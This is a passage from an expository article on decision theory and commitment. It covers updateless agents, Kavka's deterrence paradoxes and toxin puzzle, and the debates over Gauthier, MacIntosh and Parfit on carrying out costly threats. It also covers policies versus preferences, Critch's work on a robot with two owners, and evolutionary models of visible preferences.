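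McClennen also denies that a resolute agent acts against its preferences. In McClennen's view, a rational agent always does what it prefers among the acts open to it at the time, though this may not match its preferences among outcomes considered separately. A resolute A would thus prefer the act of retaliating, because its plan calls for it, while still ranking its outcome below that of yielding. Resolute choice therefore looks a little like a change of preferences, but it changes how A ranks its acts without changing how A values outcomes.

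### Whether being updateless is itself a commitment

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional agents don't need binding precommitments, because they can adopt the best disposition on the spot. LessWrong describes an updateless agent as behaving as if it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having to think of them all beforehand. This is an advantage in the mugging, where nobody could have made a binding commitment in time.

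Others regard adopting such a theory as one very general commitment to do whatever one would have wanted to commit oneself to. The dispute is partly about what the word "commitment" means. If a commitment is anything that fixes a later choice in advance, then a reliable decision procedure counts as one, and updateless agents are committed even if they never promised or signed anything.

The question has more substance for an agent that isn't updateless yet. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) asks what could move such an agent to change, given that the updateless act is, roughly speaking, bad by its current standards. Someone who chooses act by act and hears about Omega's deal after the coin lands tails would lose $100 by becoming updateless then. She had a reason to change before the toss, and she now has one for future tosses. For her, becoming updateless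 looks very much like making a commitment, which she has to do before the coin is tossed.

What counts as "in time" depends on how she thinks her choice affects predictions. Soares and Fallenstein show this with causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its act would cause. In their example, a researcher can predict the behavior of an AI system that trades shares. He has a virus that will cost him and the system at least $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident of being paid. Once the virus is out, paying saves the system at least $50 million, so a causal agent pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the system could rewrite itself before the researcher obtained its code, it would make itself refuse to pay, and he would not release the virus.

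Suppose the researcher already has a copy of the system's original code and uses it to make his prediction, taking into account that the system may rewrite itself. A causal agent reasons that nothing it does now can affect how the copy behaves. If the copy wouldn't rewrite itself, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and a system that refuses to pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. So the agent declines to rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein point out that it might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. But a system that treats its own choice and the copy's as the same computation would rewrite itself, and the researcher would predict this and not release the virus.

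So an agent that commits for causal reasons is protected only against predictions based on what it is like after committing. An agent that both chooses by policy and accepts the logical connection is also protected against predictions based on its earlier code.

The two kinds of agent also differ in stability. An agent that follows causal decision theory will sometimes have reason to replace that theory, as the share-trading system did before its code was stolen. An agent whose theory already prescribes the best policy has no such reason, and it doesn't need a penalty to make it follow the policy. Demski's *Understanding Trust* examines more generally when agents preserve their own properties as they modify themselves. Even so, a real agent may not stick to its policy. Strotz thought that people who had learned thrift but kept their old tastes would splurge now and then.

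### Acts known to be harmful when performed

An updateless agent will sometimes do things that it knows will hurt it and help nobody. The harm can be much worse than the loss of $100 in the mugging. Suppose that retaliating would leave A with −1,000 rather than 0, and that one attacker in a thousand is undeterrable. A policy of retaliating is then worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99 in advance, more than twice the 4 that A gets by yielding. If an undeterrable attacker comes, A will retaliate even though this deters nobody and A knows it will end up with −1,000 instead of 4.

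Thoma discusses the same worry about Gauthier's version of the idea and reports that Michael Bratman calls the opposing view standard. On that view, whether an act is rational depends on how well it serves the agent's ends at the time, as far as the agent can still achieve them. Lost opportunities are just facts about the past, and an agent that sacrifices itself for them is letting the "dead hand of the past" move it.

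Defenders of policy choice reply that A can't have the benefit without the disposition. As one reader of Nesov's post put it, anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens had better do X when Y happens. If A would yield to the thousandth attacker, retaliating was never its policy, and a B that understood A would have known that. The figure of 8.99 already includes the loss of 1,000, so A took that loss into account from the start. But the objector can accept all of this, because it shows that A was right to want the disposition in advance, and the objection is to what A does later.

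Another reader tried to make paying Omega feel more natural with an analogy. A lottery has two tickets left at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so a friend buys one for you, and it loses. The reader asked whether you should pay him back. One reply was that you still owe him the $100. Others pointed out that you have a friendship to look after and would like him to do the same again. Nesov's stipulations exclude such future benefits, so the lottery gives only weak support to paying Omega.

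Another reply is that the agent does not know that the act is harmful. If Omega makes predictions by simulating people, an agent who hears the request for $100 might be the simulated one, and paying would then win $10,000 for the real one. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real, and cares about the real agent's money, then paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 even after it has heard the request. LessWrong notes that agents who reason this way can reach the updateless answer without being updateless. But this works only if the prediction involves a copy that could have the same experiences as the agent. If B judges A only by A's record, A knows that the attack is real and that retaliating will leave it with −1,000.

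## Whether it is rational to carry out a costly threat

Philosophers were arguing about harmful acts of this kind long before anyone described an updateless agent, usually using the example of nuclear retaliation. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Its rival would probably learn of a bluff through leaks or spies, so the nation must actually intend to retaliate. But if the rival attacked anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to wipe out humanity. Kavka supposes that the nation would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

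Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong, which he finds at least implicitly in Aquinas, Kant and Sidgwick, among others. The principle works well for ordinary intentions, which matter mainly because they lead to acts. For example, a man whose murder plan fails only because his victim has a heart attack first is as bad as a murderer. But an intention to retaliate also affects what the other side does, and if it deters them, the retaliation never happens. Someone who tries to form such an intention need not want to carry it out.

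Kavka also argues that a rational and moral agent could not form this intention, however much good it would do, and calls such an agent "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". Pledging to retaliate would not create the intention, because a rational intention has to rest on the agent's reasons for doing the act, and here the agent has conclusive reasons against it.

The attack game raises the same problem without the moral element, since A benefits from intending to retaliate but not from retaliating. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, points out that the moral problem and the rationality problem coincide when an agent's ends are good and so urgent that it would be wrong to pursue them badly.

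### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), Kavka showed that the difficulty doesn't depend on threats. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink. You are then free to change your mind.

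You would happily be ill for a day for $1 million. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. You can see this at midnight, so you expect to change your mind, which means you don't really intend to drink. Hiring someone to kill you if you didn't drink would help, but the contract forbids incentives of this kind, along with hypnosis and forgetting the facts. Kavka concludes that we can't intend something just because intending it would benefit us. Our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe.

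Someone who wins the money and then drinks is still much better off than if she had never formed the intention, whereas in the attack game, A ends up worse off if its threat fails and it retaliates.

In the attack game, four plausible claims conflict:

- It is rational for A to form the intention to retaliate, because this gives A the best prospects.
- If it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to carry it out.
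- An act is rational only if it is the best one available by the agent's preferences at the time.
- After an attack, A still prefers yielding to retaliating.

The top two claims imply that retaliating is rational, and the bottom two imply that it isn't. Philosophers disagree about which claim to give up.

### Gauthier's argument

David Gauthier gave up the claim that a rational act must be the best one available at the time. His theory, constrained maximization, covers the prisoner's dilemma as well as threats. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. As with the psychological twins, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. A constrained maximizer cooperates with players who will cooperate only if they see that she is disposed to cooperate too. She defects in all other cases.

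If players can read each other's dispositions, two constrained maximizers get 3 each, while a player who always defects gets only 1 against a constrained maximizer. MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, notes that constrained maximizers also exploit unconditional cooperators, which would earn them 4 in this game. So even someone who cares only about her own payoff has reason to become a constrained maximizer.

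MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs Gauthier's argument about threats in detail. Applied to the attack game, it goes roughly like this:

1. It is rational to adopt whichever disposition best serves one's preferences.
2. Before B decides, the disposition that best serves A's preferences is to retaliate.
3. So it is rational for A to adopt that disposition.
4. If it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it, provided nothing has changed except that the threat has failed, which A knew might happen.
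5. So it is rational for A to retaliate after an attack, even though yielding would give it more.

Step 4 is the controversial one. Gauthier defends it partly by arguing that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so if it is rational to intend to retaliate, retaliating must be rational too. But the same premise can support the opposite conclusion, that A can't rationally intend to retaliate because retaliating is irrational. MacIntosh first responds that Gauthier seems to infer that something is true because it would be useful if it were.

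Gauthier answers that his critics judge rationality by the wrong standard. In his view, a rational agent tries to satisfy its preferences as well as it can, and sometimes does this better by choosing a good disposition and sticking to it than by choosing the best act each time. If A retaliates without reconsidering, that isn't irrational either, because it was rational to adopt a policy of not reconsidering.

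### Making oneself irrational

Derek Parfit denied that an act is rational just because it comes from a disposition that it was rational to adopt. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a robber who breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children one by one unless he opens a safe full of gold. The man doubts that handing over the gold would save them, because the robber might kill the whole family to stop them from identifying his car. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time, then asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats and torture can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber can only flee.

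Taking the drug was rational because it gave the family their best chance. But what the man says and does under its influence is still irrational, and he might hurt someone. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that Parfit returned to the point with further examples in a volume of essays for Gauthier.

The robber case is a good counterexample if step 4 covers every kind of disposition. It is less decisive against a version limited to intentions, because the man on the drug can hardly weigh reasons at all, while Gauthier's retaliator can still think clearly about what it is doing.

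Gauthier had argued that anyone who accepts a policy of deterrence can't consistently reject the acts it requires. Lewis replies that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so someone can consistently approve of the first and condemn the second. Unfortunately, forming the intention, which the agent should do, may cause the agent to retaliate, which it shouldn't do.

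Both acts belong to one person, however, and Lewis asks what we should think of that person. He considers the officers who stand ready to launch nuclear missiles. If deterrence really depends on their intention to retaliate, they have protected their country in the best way possible. They are also prepared to massacre huge numbers of people for revenge, most of whom are themselves victims of the enemy's rulers. Lewis's answer is that such a person is a strange mixture of good and evil, and that we don't need an overall verdict. (He also thinks that actual American nuclear deterrence has nothing to do with the paradox. A country may be able to deter attacks by bluffing, by automating retaliation, or just by leaving the enemy unsure what would happen.)

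This answer leaves A with its original problem, because B can predict that a rational A will yield. So A has to lose some of its rationality, as the man with the drug did, or give up control of the decision. Kavka likewise thinks it can be rational to delegate the decision to a machine, to someone who would want to retaliate, or to an altered future self.

### Asking again after the attack

Mark Vorobej criticized Gauthier's argument in 1986 by applying Gauthier's test a second time. A disposition to retaliate is best for A before B decides, but a disposition to yield is better once B has attacked. If acts are rational when they come from the best disposition, A should then adopt the disposition to yield and act on it. A can foresee this, so it can't rationally intend to retaliate. Vorobej thus keeps the link between rational intention and rational action, but rejects the claim that A can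 rationally form the intention.

Gauthier objects that this counts the same loss twice, because A allowed for the possibility of failure when it chose its disposition. MacIntosh answers that the situation has changed, because after the attack the disposition can no longer deter B and can only cause retaliation. Gauthier might instead say that his agent doesn't recalculate, but after an attack it would be better for A to be an agent that does.

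MacIntosh concedes that a rule could avoid this by always referring back to the disposition that was best before the other side acted, but he thinks Gauthier has no good reason to single out that moment. An updateless agent follows such a rule. It gets the same answer before and after the attack, so Vorobej's argument can't show that its rule is inconsistent. The objection to relying on old beliefs still applies.

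Perhaps A could make its disposition impossible to revoke. MacIntosh argues that Gauthier then faces a dilemma:

- If A can revoke the disposition, it should do so after an attack, so it isn't rational to retaliate.
- If A can't revoke the disposition, it will retaliate, but it won't be making a free choice when it does so.

An irrevocable disposition is like a doomsday machine in A's head. Installing it may well have been rational, and it may still get A its payoff of 10. But Gauthier wanted A to choose the retaliation itself freely and rationally at the time.

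One could reply that A freely chose to install the disposition, and that retaliating is part of that act. MacIntosh compares this to a man who puts slow-acting poison in someone's soup. The man changes his mind after the victim drinks it, but there is no antidote. He killed his victim freely, even though he didn't choose to do so after the victim drank the soup. In the same way, A could be responsible for its retaliation without choosing it after the attack.

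Mintoff (2000), in *Is Rational and Voluntary Constraint Possible?*, defends Gauthier against this dilemma by proposing an account of rational intention on which someone can keep to a constraint both rationally and voluntarily. In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, he argues that adopting an intention can make it rational to do what one intends, using a sincere agreement as his main example. On this view, an act can be rational even if it would not be the best one available without the intention.

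The defence seems easier to accept for agreements than for threats. If your partner has already kept her side of an agreement, she has a claim on you to keep yours. After a failed threat, nobody has a similar claim on A to retaliate. How much force an intention has also matters. The review of the Gauthier volume describes John Broome's view that an intention isn't itself a reason to act, but has normative force as long as the agent doesn't repudiate it. If an intention has only that force, A can repudiate it and yield.

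### Keeping promises but not threats

Gauthier later abandoned his view that it can be rational to carry out a costly threat. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh 2013) describes the theory he published in 1994. Under this theory, it is rational to form an intention only if you expect that carrying it out will leave you better off than if you had never formed it, and it is rational to carry it out only if you still expect this when the time comes.

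A's threat fails the test, because retaliating would leave A with 0 instead of 4. An intention to drink the toxin should pass, since $1 million and a day's illness are better than nothing. So should an intention to cooperate with someone who will cooperate first if she expects you to do the same. You could get 4 by defecting after she has cooperated, but the 3 you get by cooperating is still more than the 1 you would have got without the intention. Gauthier therefore still rejects the claim that a rational act must be the best one available at the time, but he now agrees with Vorobej that it isn't rational to form the intention to carry out a threat like A's.

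The new test also rules out some useful promises. Suppose another player will defect if you don't commit yourself to cooperating, but has an 80 percent chance of cooperating if you do. With the payoffs above, committing is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average, compared with 1 if you don't. But one time in five you will have to cooperate after she has defected, and you will get 0. MacIntosh points out that this commitment looks like a promise but has the structure of a threat, and Gauthier accepts that his test forbids it.

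So the 1994 theory gives up some ex ante optimal commitments to avoid acts that leave the agent worse off than if it had never committed. In the attack game with one undeterrable attacker in ten, A would get 4 instead of an average of 9. MacIntosh also thinks Vorobej's kind of objection applies to the new theory, because once the other player has cooperated, the agent does better by dropping its intention than by carrying it out.

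### Changing what one prefers

MacIntosh thinks that A should change its preferences. He accepts that a rational act has to be the best one by the agent's preferences at the time, and that nobody can rationally intend an irrational act. But he rejects the assumption that A still prefers yielding after an attack. If A has modified its values, as its original values recommend, it retaliates because it now prefers to.

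This also deals with the problem of asking again after the attack. If an A with a penalty for yielding asks which preferences would serve it best, judged by the ones it has, the answer is to keep them. Going back to its old preferences would make it yield, which it now ranks below retaliating. (Whether this betrays the old values is a separate question.)

MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, answers many objections, including that the new preferences would be incoherent. Lewis had considered implanting a desire to retaliate that doesn't fit with the agent's other desires, so that retaliating would fulfil that desire but wouldn't serve the agent's desires as a whole. An example is a bonus for retaliating that is too small to change A's choice. MacIntosh replies that A has to change its whole ranking so that it prefers retaliating to yielding,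 all things considered.

The toxin puzzle seems to raise a harder problem of coherence, because it is odd to hate nausea in general but want it from this glass. MacIntosh answers that the new preference is for a package, namely nausea that someone has paid you $1 million to intend. You can hate all other nausea and still treat like cases alike, since you would want to drink again if you got the same offer. He recommends changing your preferences no more than necessary, so you shouldn't come to love nausea, and a nation that wants to deter attacks shouldn't come to love harming people.

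Another objection is that A wants to retaliate only as a means of deterring B. Once deterrence has failed, retaliating no longer serves that purpose, so A should lose interest in it. MacIntosh says that this confuses the reason for having a preference with what the preference is for. A has an instrumental reason to acquire the preference, but the preference it acquires is for retaliating for its own sake. A merely instrumental preference would disappear as soon as B attacked, so it wouldn't deter B.

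Kavka raised a related worry as a referee for the paper. If the only justification for a preference is that it serves an earlier one, and that one serves a still earlier one, it is hard to see why it should matter whether any of them are satisfied. MacIntosh replies that a basic preference doesn't need a justification to matter to someone, because having it already means caring about the thing preferred. You might simply have been born liking chocolate, and this can give you reason to want other things.

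It is less clear that anyone could change their preferences just by seeing that the change would benefit them. MacIntosh compares changing a preference to forming a belief. When you get good evidence for something, you normally believe it without having to do anything to yourself. He thinks a fully rational agent's preferences would respond in the same direct way to the advantages of changing them. Changing one preference may mean changing many others, but learning that it will rain also changes many beliefs.

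One objection is that wanting to retaliate because the desire is useful looks like believing something because someone offered you money to believe it, which MacIntosh agrees would be irrational. He answers that beliefs have to follow the evidence, while no corresponding standard rules out changing a basic preference for practical reasons. But the usefulness of wanting something seems to give you only a reason to want to want it, not a reason to want it. MacIntosh holds that in cases like these it gives you both. This is probably the least convincing part of his theory, because Kavka's puzzles arose from the same gap between reasons for having an attitude and reasons for acting on it.

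MacIntosh suggests that agents whose preferences don't respond so directly can change them by other means, such as conditioning, and weigh the drawbacks against the expected gain. If one attacker in ten is undeterrable, becoming a retaliator gains A an average of 5, so a treatment is worth having if its drawbacks amount to less than 5. This won't help in the toxin puzzle, where the contract rules out hypnosis and similar tricks. Someone who can't directly make herself want to drink the toxin won't get the money, and MacIntosh says she has an excuse but isn't ideally rational.

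## When a policy can be rewritten as a preference, and when it cannot

An agent that has acquired a desire to retaliate and an updateless agent that keeps its old values both retaliate after an attack. B can't tell them apart by what they do, so they may seem to be one agent described in two ways.

Any policy that prescribes one act, π(s), in each situation s can be rewritten as a preference. An agent will follow the policy everywhere if it maximises a new utility function v that is 1 when it does π(s) in s and 0 when it does anything else. A milder version keeps the original utility function u and subtracts a penalty whenever the agent departs from the policy. The penalty only has to be larger than anything the agent could gain by departing. For the policy of retaliating in the attack game, the penalty of 5 on yielding described earlier is enough.

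The argument also works for silly policies. If A yields on weekdays and retaliates at weekends, some v is maximised by doing exactly that. So we can't predict what A will do from the fact that it maximises some utility function, unless we also know what the function can depend on. Here v depends on the situation and the act, while A's original values in the attack game depend only on the outcome. If the new values must also depend only on outcomes, some policies have no matching preference.

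### Acting as if one had other preferences

In 1974 the economist Amartya Sen suggested that people could benefit by acting as if they had different preferences. *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Macintosh 1991) sets out the three preference orderings that Sen compared.

| Ordering | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Only the other cooperates | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only I cooperate |
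| Assurance | Both cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Both defect | Only I cooperate |
| Other-regarding | Both cooperate | Only I cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Both defect |

Two players with the top ordering both defect and get 1 each in the version of the game used above. If they act as if they had other-regarding preferences, they both cooperate and get 3 each. Acting on assurance preferences has the same effect if each player is confident that the other will cooperate. The players then do better by their actual preferences, which are still those in the top row. Writing on Sen's critique of self-interest, Peacock notes that Sen described commitment in very similar terms and refused to attribute to the agent a goal underlying her choices. Sen would presumably deny that someone who reliably acts on another ordering has thereby adopted it.

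Macintosh thinks it matters whether someone has a preference ordering or only acts on it. Suppose you keep your prisoner's dilemma preferences, but dispose yourself to act on other-regarding ones with anyone similarly disposed. Unless you are updateless, you then face the same problem as someone who reconsiders after the attack, because once the other player has chosen, defecting would better satisfy your real preferences.

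Adding the other-regarding ordering to the old one doesn't work either. You would then prefer exploiting a cooperator to cooperating with her, and also prefer the reverse, which Macintosh calls an ill-ordered set of preferences. A penalty avoids this because it gives each act a single total. If you replaced the old ordering with the other-regarding one, you would cooperate even with people who defect, and get 0.

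Macintosh's solution is to prefer to behave like one of Gauthier's constrained maximizers. But this preference is no longer a ranking of payoffs, because it depends on how the other player makes her choices.

Pruss comes closest to treating the two routes as one. In his model, lowering the value of a scenario by some amount is equivalent to committing with that strength to prevent it. A penalty of 5 makes A refuse to yield as long as yielding would gain it less than 5. If an attacker raised the stakes so that yielding was worth 7 more than retaliating, this A would yield, but an A with a policy of always retaliating would still retaliate. One could keep the two equivalent by adding an exception to the policy or increasing the penalty, but they have to match at every level of stakes.

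Pruss meant his model as an improvement on policies. He worried that an agent with a policy of refusing blackmailers could drop it once someone blackmailed him, and would gain by doing so. He also treats the lowered utility as a real loss. When a reader suggested that the penalty comes from guilt and other people's disapproval, Pruss replied that failing to keep a commitment itself makes one worse off, whatever one feels. On that view, an A that breaks its commitment and yields really ends up with −1, though it still gets 4 by its original values.

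### A mixture that no ranking of outcomes favours

The equivalence between policies and preferences fails most clearly for randomised policies. If A retaliates with probability 0.55, B expects to lose 0.05 by attacking, which is just enough to deter B. Against those who attack anyway, A expects to get 1.8, instead of the 0 it would get by always retaliating.

Suppose A tries to get the same result by changing how it values outcomes. Let y and r be its new values for yielding and retaliating after an attack. If it retaliates with probability π, its expected utility is (1 − π)y + πr, which is linear in π. A therefore does best by always retaliating if r is greater than y, and by always yielding if y is greater. Retaliating with probability 0.55 is optimal only if r and y are equal, in which case every other probability is just as good.

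An indifferent A could still retaliate 55 percent of the time, but not because of its values. B would have to know how A breaks ties, and a rule for breaking ties is a policy. The tie also depends on A disliking yielding by exactly the right amount. If A disliked it even slightly more, it would always retaliate, and if slightly less, it would always yield and B would attack.

In some cases A loses the whole benefit of committing if it can only change its preferences. When 65 percent of attackers are undeterrable, always retaliating gives A an average of 3.5 and always yielding gives it 4. A then has no reason to acquire a preference for retaliating, so it gets 4, while the mixed policy would give it 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 1.8 = 4.67.

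A can get around this if it cares about more than the outcome. Suppose it draws lots after an attack, with a 55 percent chance of drawing "retaliate", and gives itself a penalty of 5 for yielding after that draw. It will then prefer to retaliate when it draws "retaliate" and to yield when it doesn't. But the penalty must also apply to yielding without a draw, because A would rather yield for a guaranteed 4 than draw lots for an expected 1.8. The penalty must also depend on the first draw alone, or A will keep drawing until it can yield. A's preferences now have to depend on its past draws, which it didn't care about before.

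A could instead value the probability itself, for example by losing utility in proportion to the square of the distance between π and 0.55. It would then strictly prefer the mixture. But it would no longer rank policies by the probability-weighted average utility of their outcomes, so it would not be an expected utility maximiser over outcomes.

### Different acts for the same outcomes

Even a deterministic policy can prescribe different acts when the possible outcomes are the same, which a ranking of outcomes can't do. An updateless A yields to attackers who it knows couldn't learn its policy and retaliates against those who could, though it chooses between payoffs of 4 and 0 in both cases. A penalty on yielding would make it retaliate against both, unless the penalty depended on what the attacker knew. Similarly, an agent that paid Omega because it had come to prefer having $100 less would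 also prefer to lose $100 to a pickpocket.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to collect as much reward as it can, have studied a more precise version of this limit. With a Markov reward function, the reward depends only on the current situation, not on how the system got there. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that each of three types of task includes some that no such function can express.

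A robot goes through two rooms and turns left or right in each. Its owner wants it to turn the same way both times but doesn't care which way. If the reward in each room depends only on the turn the robot makes there, the rewards for left-left and right-right add up to the same total as those for left-right and right-left, because each pair of routes contains the same four turns. The two acceptable routes therefore cannot both earn more than the two unacceptable ones. They can if the reward in the second room also depends on the turn in the first, because the owner can then reward the robot for repeating its first turn.

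### A robot with two owners

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studies a machine that acts for two owners with different beliefs. In his example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. They know they disagree, and neither has persuaded the other.

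If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. But it could give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. This is in effect a bet that each owner expects to win, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. This policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one owner without being worse for the other.

Suppose the robot gives Alice's utility a fixed weight r and Bob's a weight of 1 − r, and maximises the weighted sum after it has seen the cake. Giving Alice everything scores 30r, halving the cake scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r). The colour doesn't affect these scores. The robot therefore gives Bob everything if r is below 1/3, halves the cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3. Ties occur when r is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, and Critch shows that the robot still can't do as well as the bet by using the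 colour to break them. At r = 1/3, for instance, Alice can't expect more than 20.

Critch proves that a robot following a Pareto optimal policy must multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the robot has since observed. If the weights start equal and the cake looks red, they shift to a ratio of nine to one in Alice's favour. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, giving her the whole cake scores 27, compared with 20 for halving it and 3 for giving it all to Bob. If the owners have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and the result reduces to Harsanyi's older theorem.

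But fixed weights fail only if the robot applies them after it has seen the cake. Suppose it instead uses equal weights to choose a whole policy in advance, and calculates each owner's expected utility from that owner's beliefs. The bet then scores 27 and halving the cake scores 20, so the robot chooses the bet. Its weights stay the same throughout, though they seem to shift if we look at one act at a time. Similarly, an updateless A applies unchanged values to whole policies, and so retaliates as if its values had changed.

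Critch also shows that the policy is optimal for a single agent with a single utility function, if that agent believes a hidden coin toss has settled both how the world works and whose utility matters. Either Alice's beliefs are right and the agent should maximise her utility, or Bob's are right and it should maximise his. A red cake is then evidence that the coin landed on Alice's side. Critch calls the coin a fiction, and neither owner believes in it. We can therefore rewrite the policy as a preference, but only if we also give the agent this strange belief.

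The weights may also fail to single out the policy the owners want. Suppose Alice and Bob agree about the colour and settle on a policy worth 10 to her and 25 to him. The robot can carry this out by tossing a fair coin to choose between halving the cake and giving it all to Bob. At r = 1/3, both options and every mixture of them score 20, so the robot is indifferent between them, just as A was between yielding and retaliating. Critch suggests changing the owners' utility functions very slightly to remove such ties.

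In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) expect contracts between people with different beliefs to contain implicit bets of this kind. They add that both sides must still be willing to uphold the contract once they know who won the bet. If the cake is red, Bob gets nothing and would rather have a robot that split the cake in half, much as A would rather yield once B has attacked.

### Whether the right values make a new decision theory unnecessary

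Schwarz uses the link between policies and preferences to challenge functional decision theory. Its defenders point out that its followers do well, partly because blackmailers leave them alone. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz replies that a causal agent can get the same benefit if we "tweak the agents' utility function". In his example, Stormy considers blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion. If Donald is so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than pay her, he will refuse for ordinary causal reasons. Stormy can foresee this, so causal reasoners with a "vengeful streak" rarely face blackmail either.

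Schwarz deals with cooperation in the same way. Twinky and her clone each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish Twinky confesses. But suppose she cares about her clone's years in prison as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, they serve two years in total if Twinky stays silent too and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, they serve ten either way. Twinky therefore can't do worse by staying silent. If she cares about the clone's years only half as much as her own, she has Sen's assurance ordering, and will stay silent only if she thinks it likely enough that her clone will too.

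Defenders of functional decision theory can reply that this changes the problem instead of solving it, because the example specified what Donald wanted and a proud Donald wants something else. They can also object that each problem needs its own adjustment, such as pride in Donald's case and sympathy in Twinky's. Schwarz accepts that his caring agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

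The reply is right that the case of a proud Donald doesn't show whether it is rational to refuse Stormy while still preferring to pay her. But Schwarz was also answering an argument from success, and that answer seems good. A proud Donald and a Donald who follows functional decision theory both avoid blackmail and are better off by Donald's original values, so avoiding blackmail isn't evidence that functional decision theory is correct. Schwarz thinks which agent does better depends on the environment, on how we measure success and on what the agents care about, and he allows that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with functional decision theory.

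Giving the agent a general desire to follow the best policy would avoid the need for separate adjustments. But the agent would then need its original values to work out which policy was best. It would be hard to say whether such an agent had changed its values or its way of choosing, and it would act the same either way.

The difference matters when something unplanned happens. Suppose that after an attack A discovers a third option, calling in an ally, which would leave A with 7 and B with −5. If A still uses its original values to assess policies, it can work out that calling the ally would deter B just as well as retaliating and would leave A better off if deterrence failed. An A with a penalty on yielding also calls the ally, because it values this at 7 and retaliating at 0. But an A that gets 1 for retaliating and 0 for anything else retaliates, and so does an A with a bonus of 12 for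 retaliating. All four behave identically in the original attack game, so in that game writing A's commitment as a rule or as a number in the payoff table is only a difference in description.

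## What other parties must be able to verify

B has to find out that A's commitment exists, but whether it is a rule or a preference makes no difference to B. Suppose B detects the commitment with probability q, in which case A gets 10. Otherwise B assumes that A will yield and attacks, A retaliates, and A gets 0. A's expected payoff is 10q with the commitment and 4 without it, so committing is better for A only if q is above 0.4.

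The threshold is the same for both routes because A's original values assign 0 to retaliation, whether A is following a policy or has come to want revenge. If one attacker in ten is undeterrable, the commitment is worth 9q, and q has to exceed 0.44. Retaliating with probability just over 6/11 works at a lower q. A then gets about 1.8 when B attacks, so if every attacker can be deterred, this policy beats having no commitment once q passes about 0.27. But B then has to detect the probability that A will retaliate, and one past act of retaliating or yielding is little evidence of that probability.

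### Visible and hidden preferences

Economists have studied the value of having preferences that others can observe, using models in which preferences evolve. People in these models act on whatever preferences they have, but each type of preference spreads according to the true payoffs it earns, which correspond to A's original values.

In *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* (1997; journal publication 2001), Ely and Yilankaya consider a population whose members meet at random to play a game. They show that overall play must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the true payoffs. This result depends on people being unable to see each other's preferences, since a hidden preference, like firm 1's hidden taste for sales, can't benefit its owner.

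The attack game has two kinds of Nash equilibrium, and hidden preferences are compatible with both. If more than 6/11 of As would retaliate, B does best to leave every A alone, and retaliators and yielders both get 10. But if there are even a few undeterrable attackers, retaliators get 0 against them while yielders get 4, so retaliators become rarer until B attacks everyone. Ely and Yilankaya also show that, under weak further assumptions, play must be a perfect equilibrium, meaning one that survives small chances of mistakes. In the attack game, the only perfect equilibrium is the one in which B attacks and A yields.

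Visible preferences can survive even when they leave everyone worse off. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton) describes earlier models in which each player adds some multiple of the other's payoff to its own. For the market with two firms, the formula it reports gives a multiple of −1/3, so each firm counts a rival's gain of 3 as a loss of 1. Each firm then sells 4.5 units and earns 13.5, instead of the 16 it would earn if neither were spiteful. If only one firm dropped its spite, its profit would fall to about 13.

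Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) allowed every possible preference to compete, and found that no wasteful outcome is stable if preferences are visible. In the market, mutant firms could sell 4.5 units against spiteful firms, as those firms do, but only 3 against each other. Two mutants would then earn 18 each, so mutants would spread. Biologists and economists call this a secret handshake. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton answer that the handshake takes a more complicated strategy than always selling the same amount, and that a penalty for this complexity could stop the mutants from spreading.

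Dekel and colleagues also studied preferences that people see only some of the time. For outcomes in which nobody randomises, a small departure from perfect visibility, or from no visibility, changes the results little. The one exception is that a wasteful equilibrium that is stable when preferences are completely hidden may stop being stable if people have even a slight chance of seeing them.

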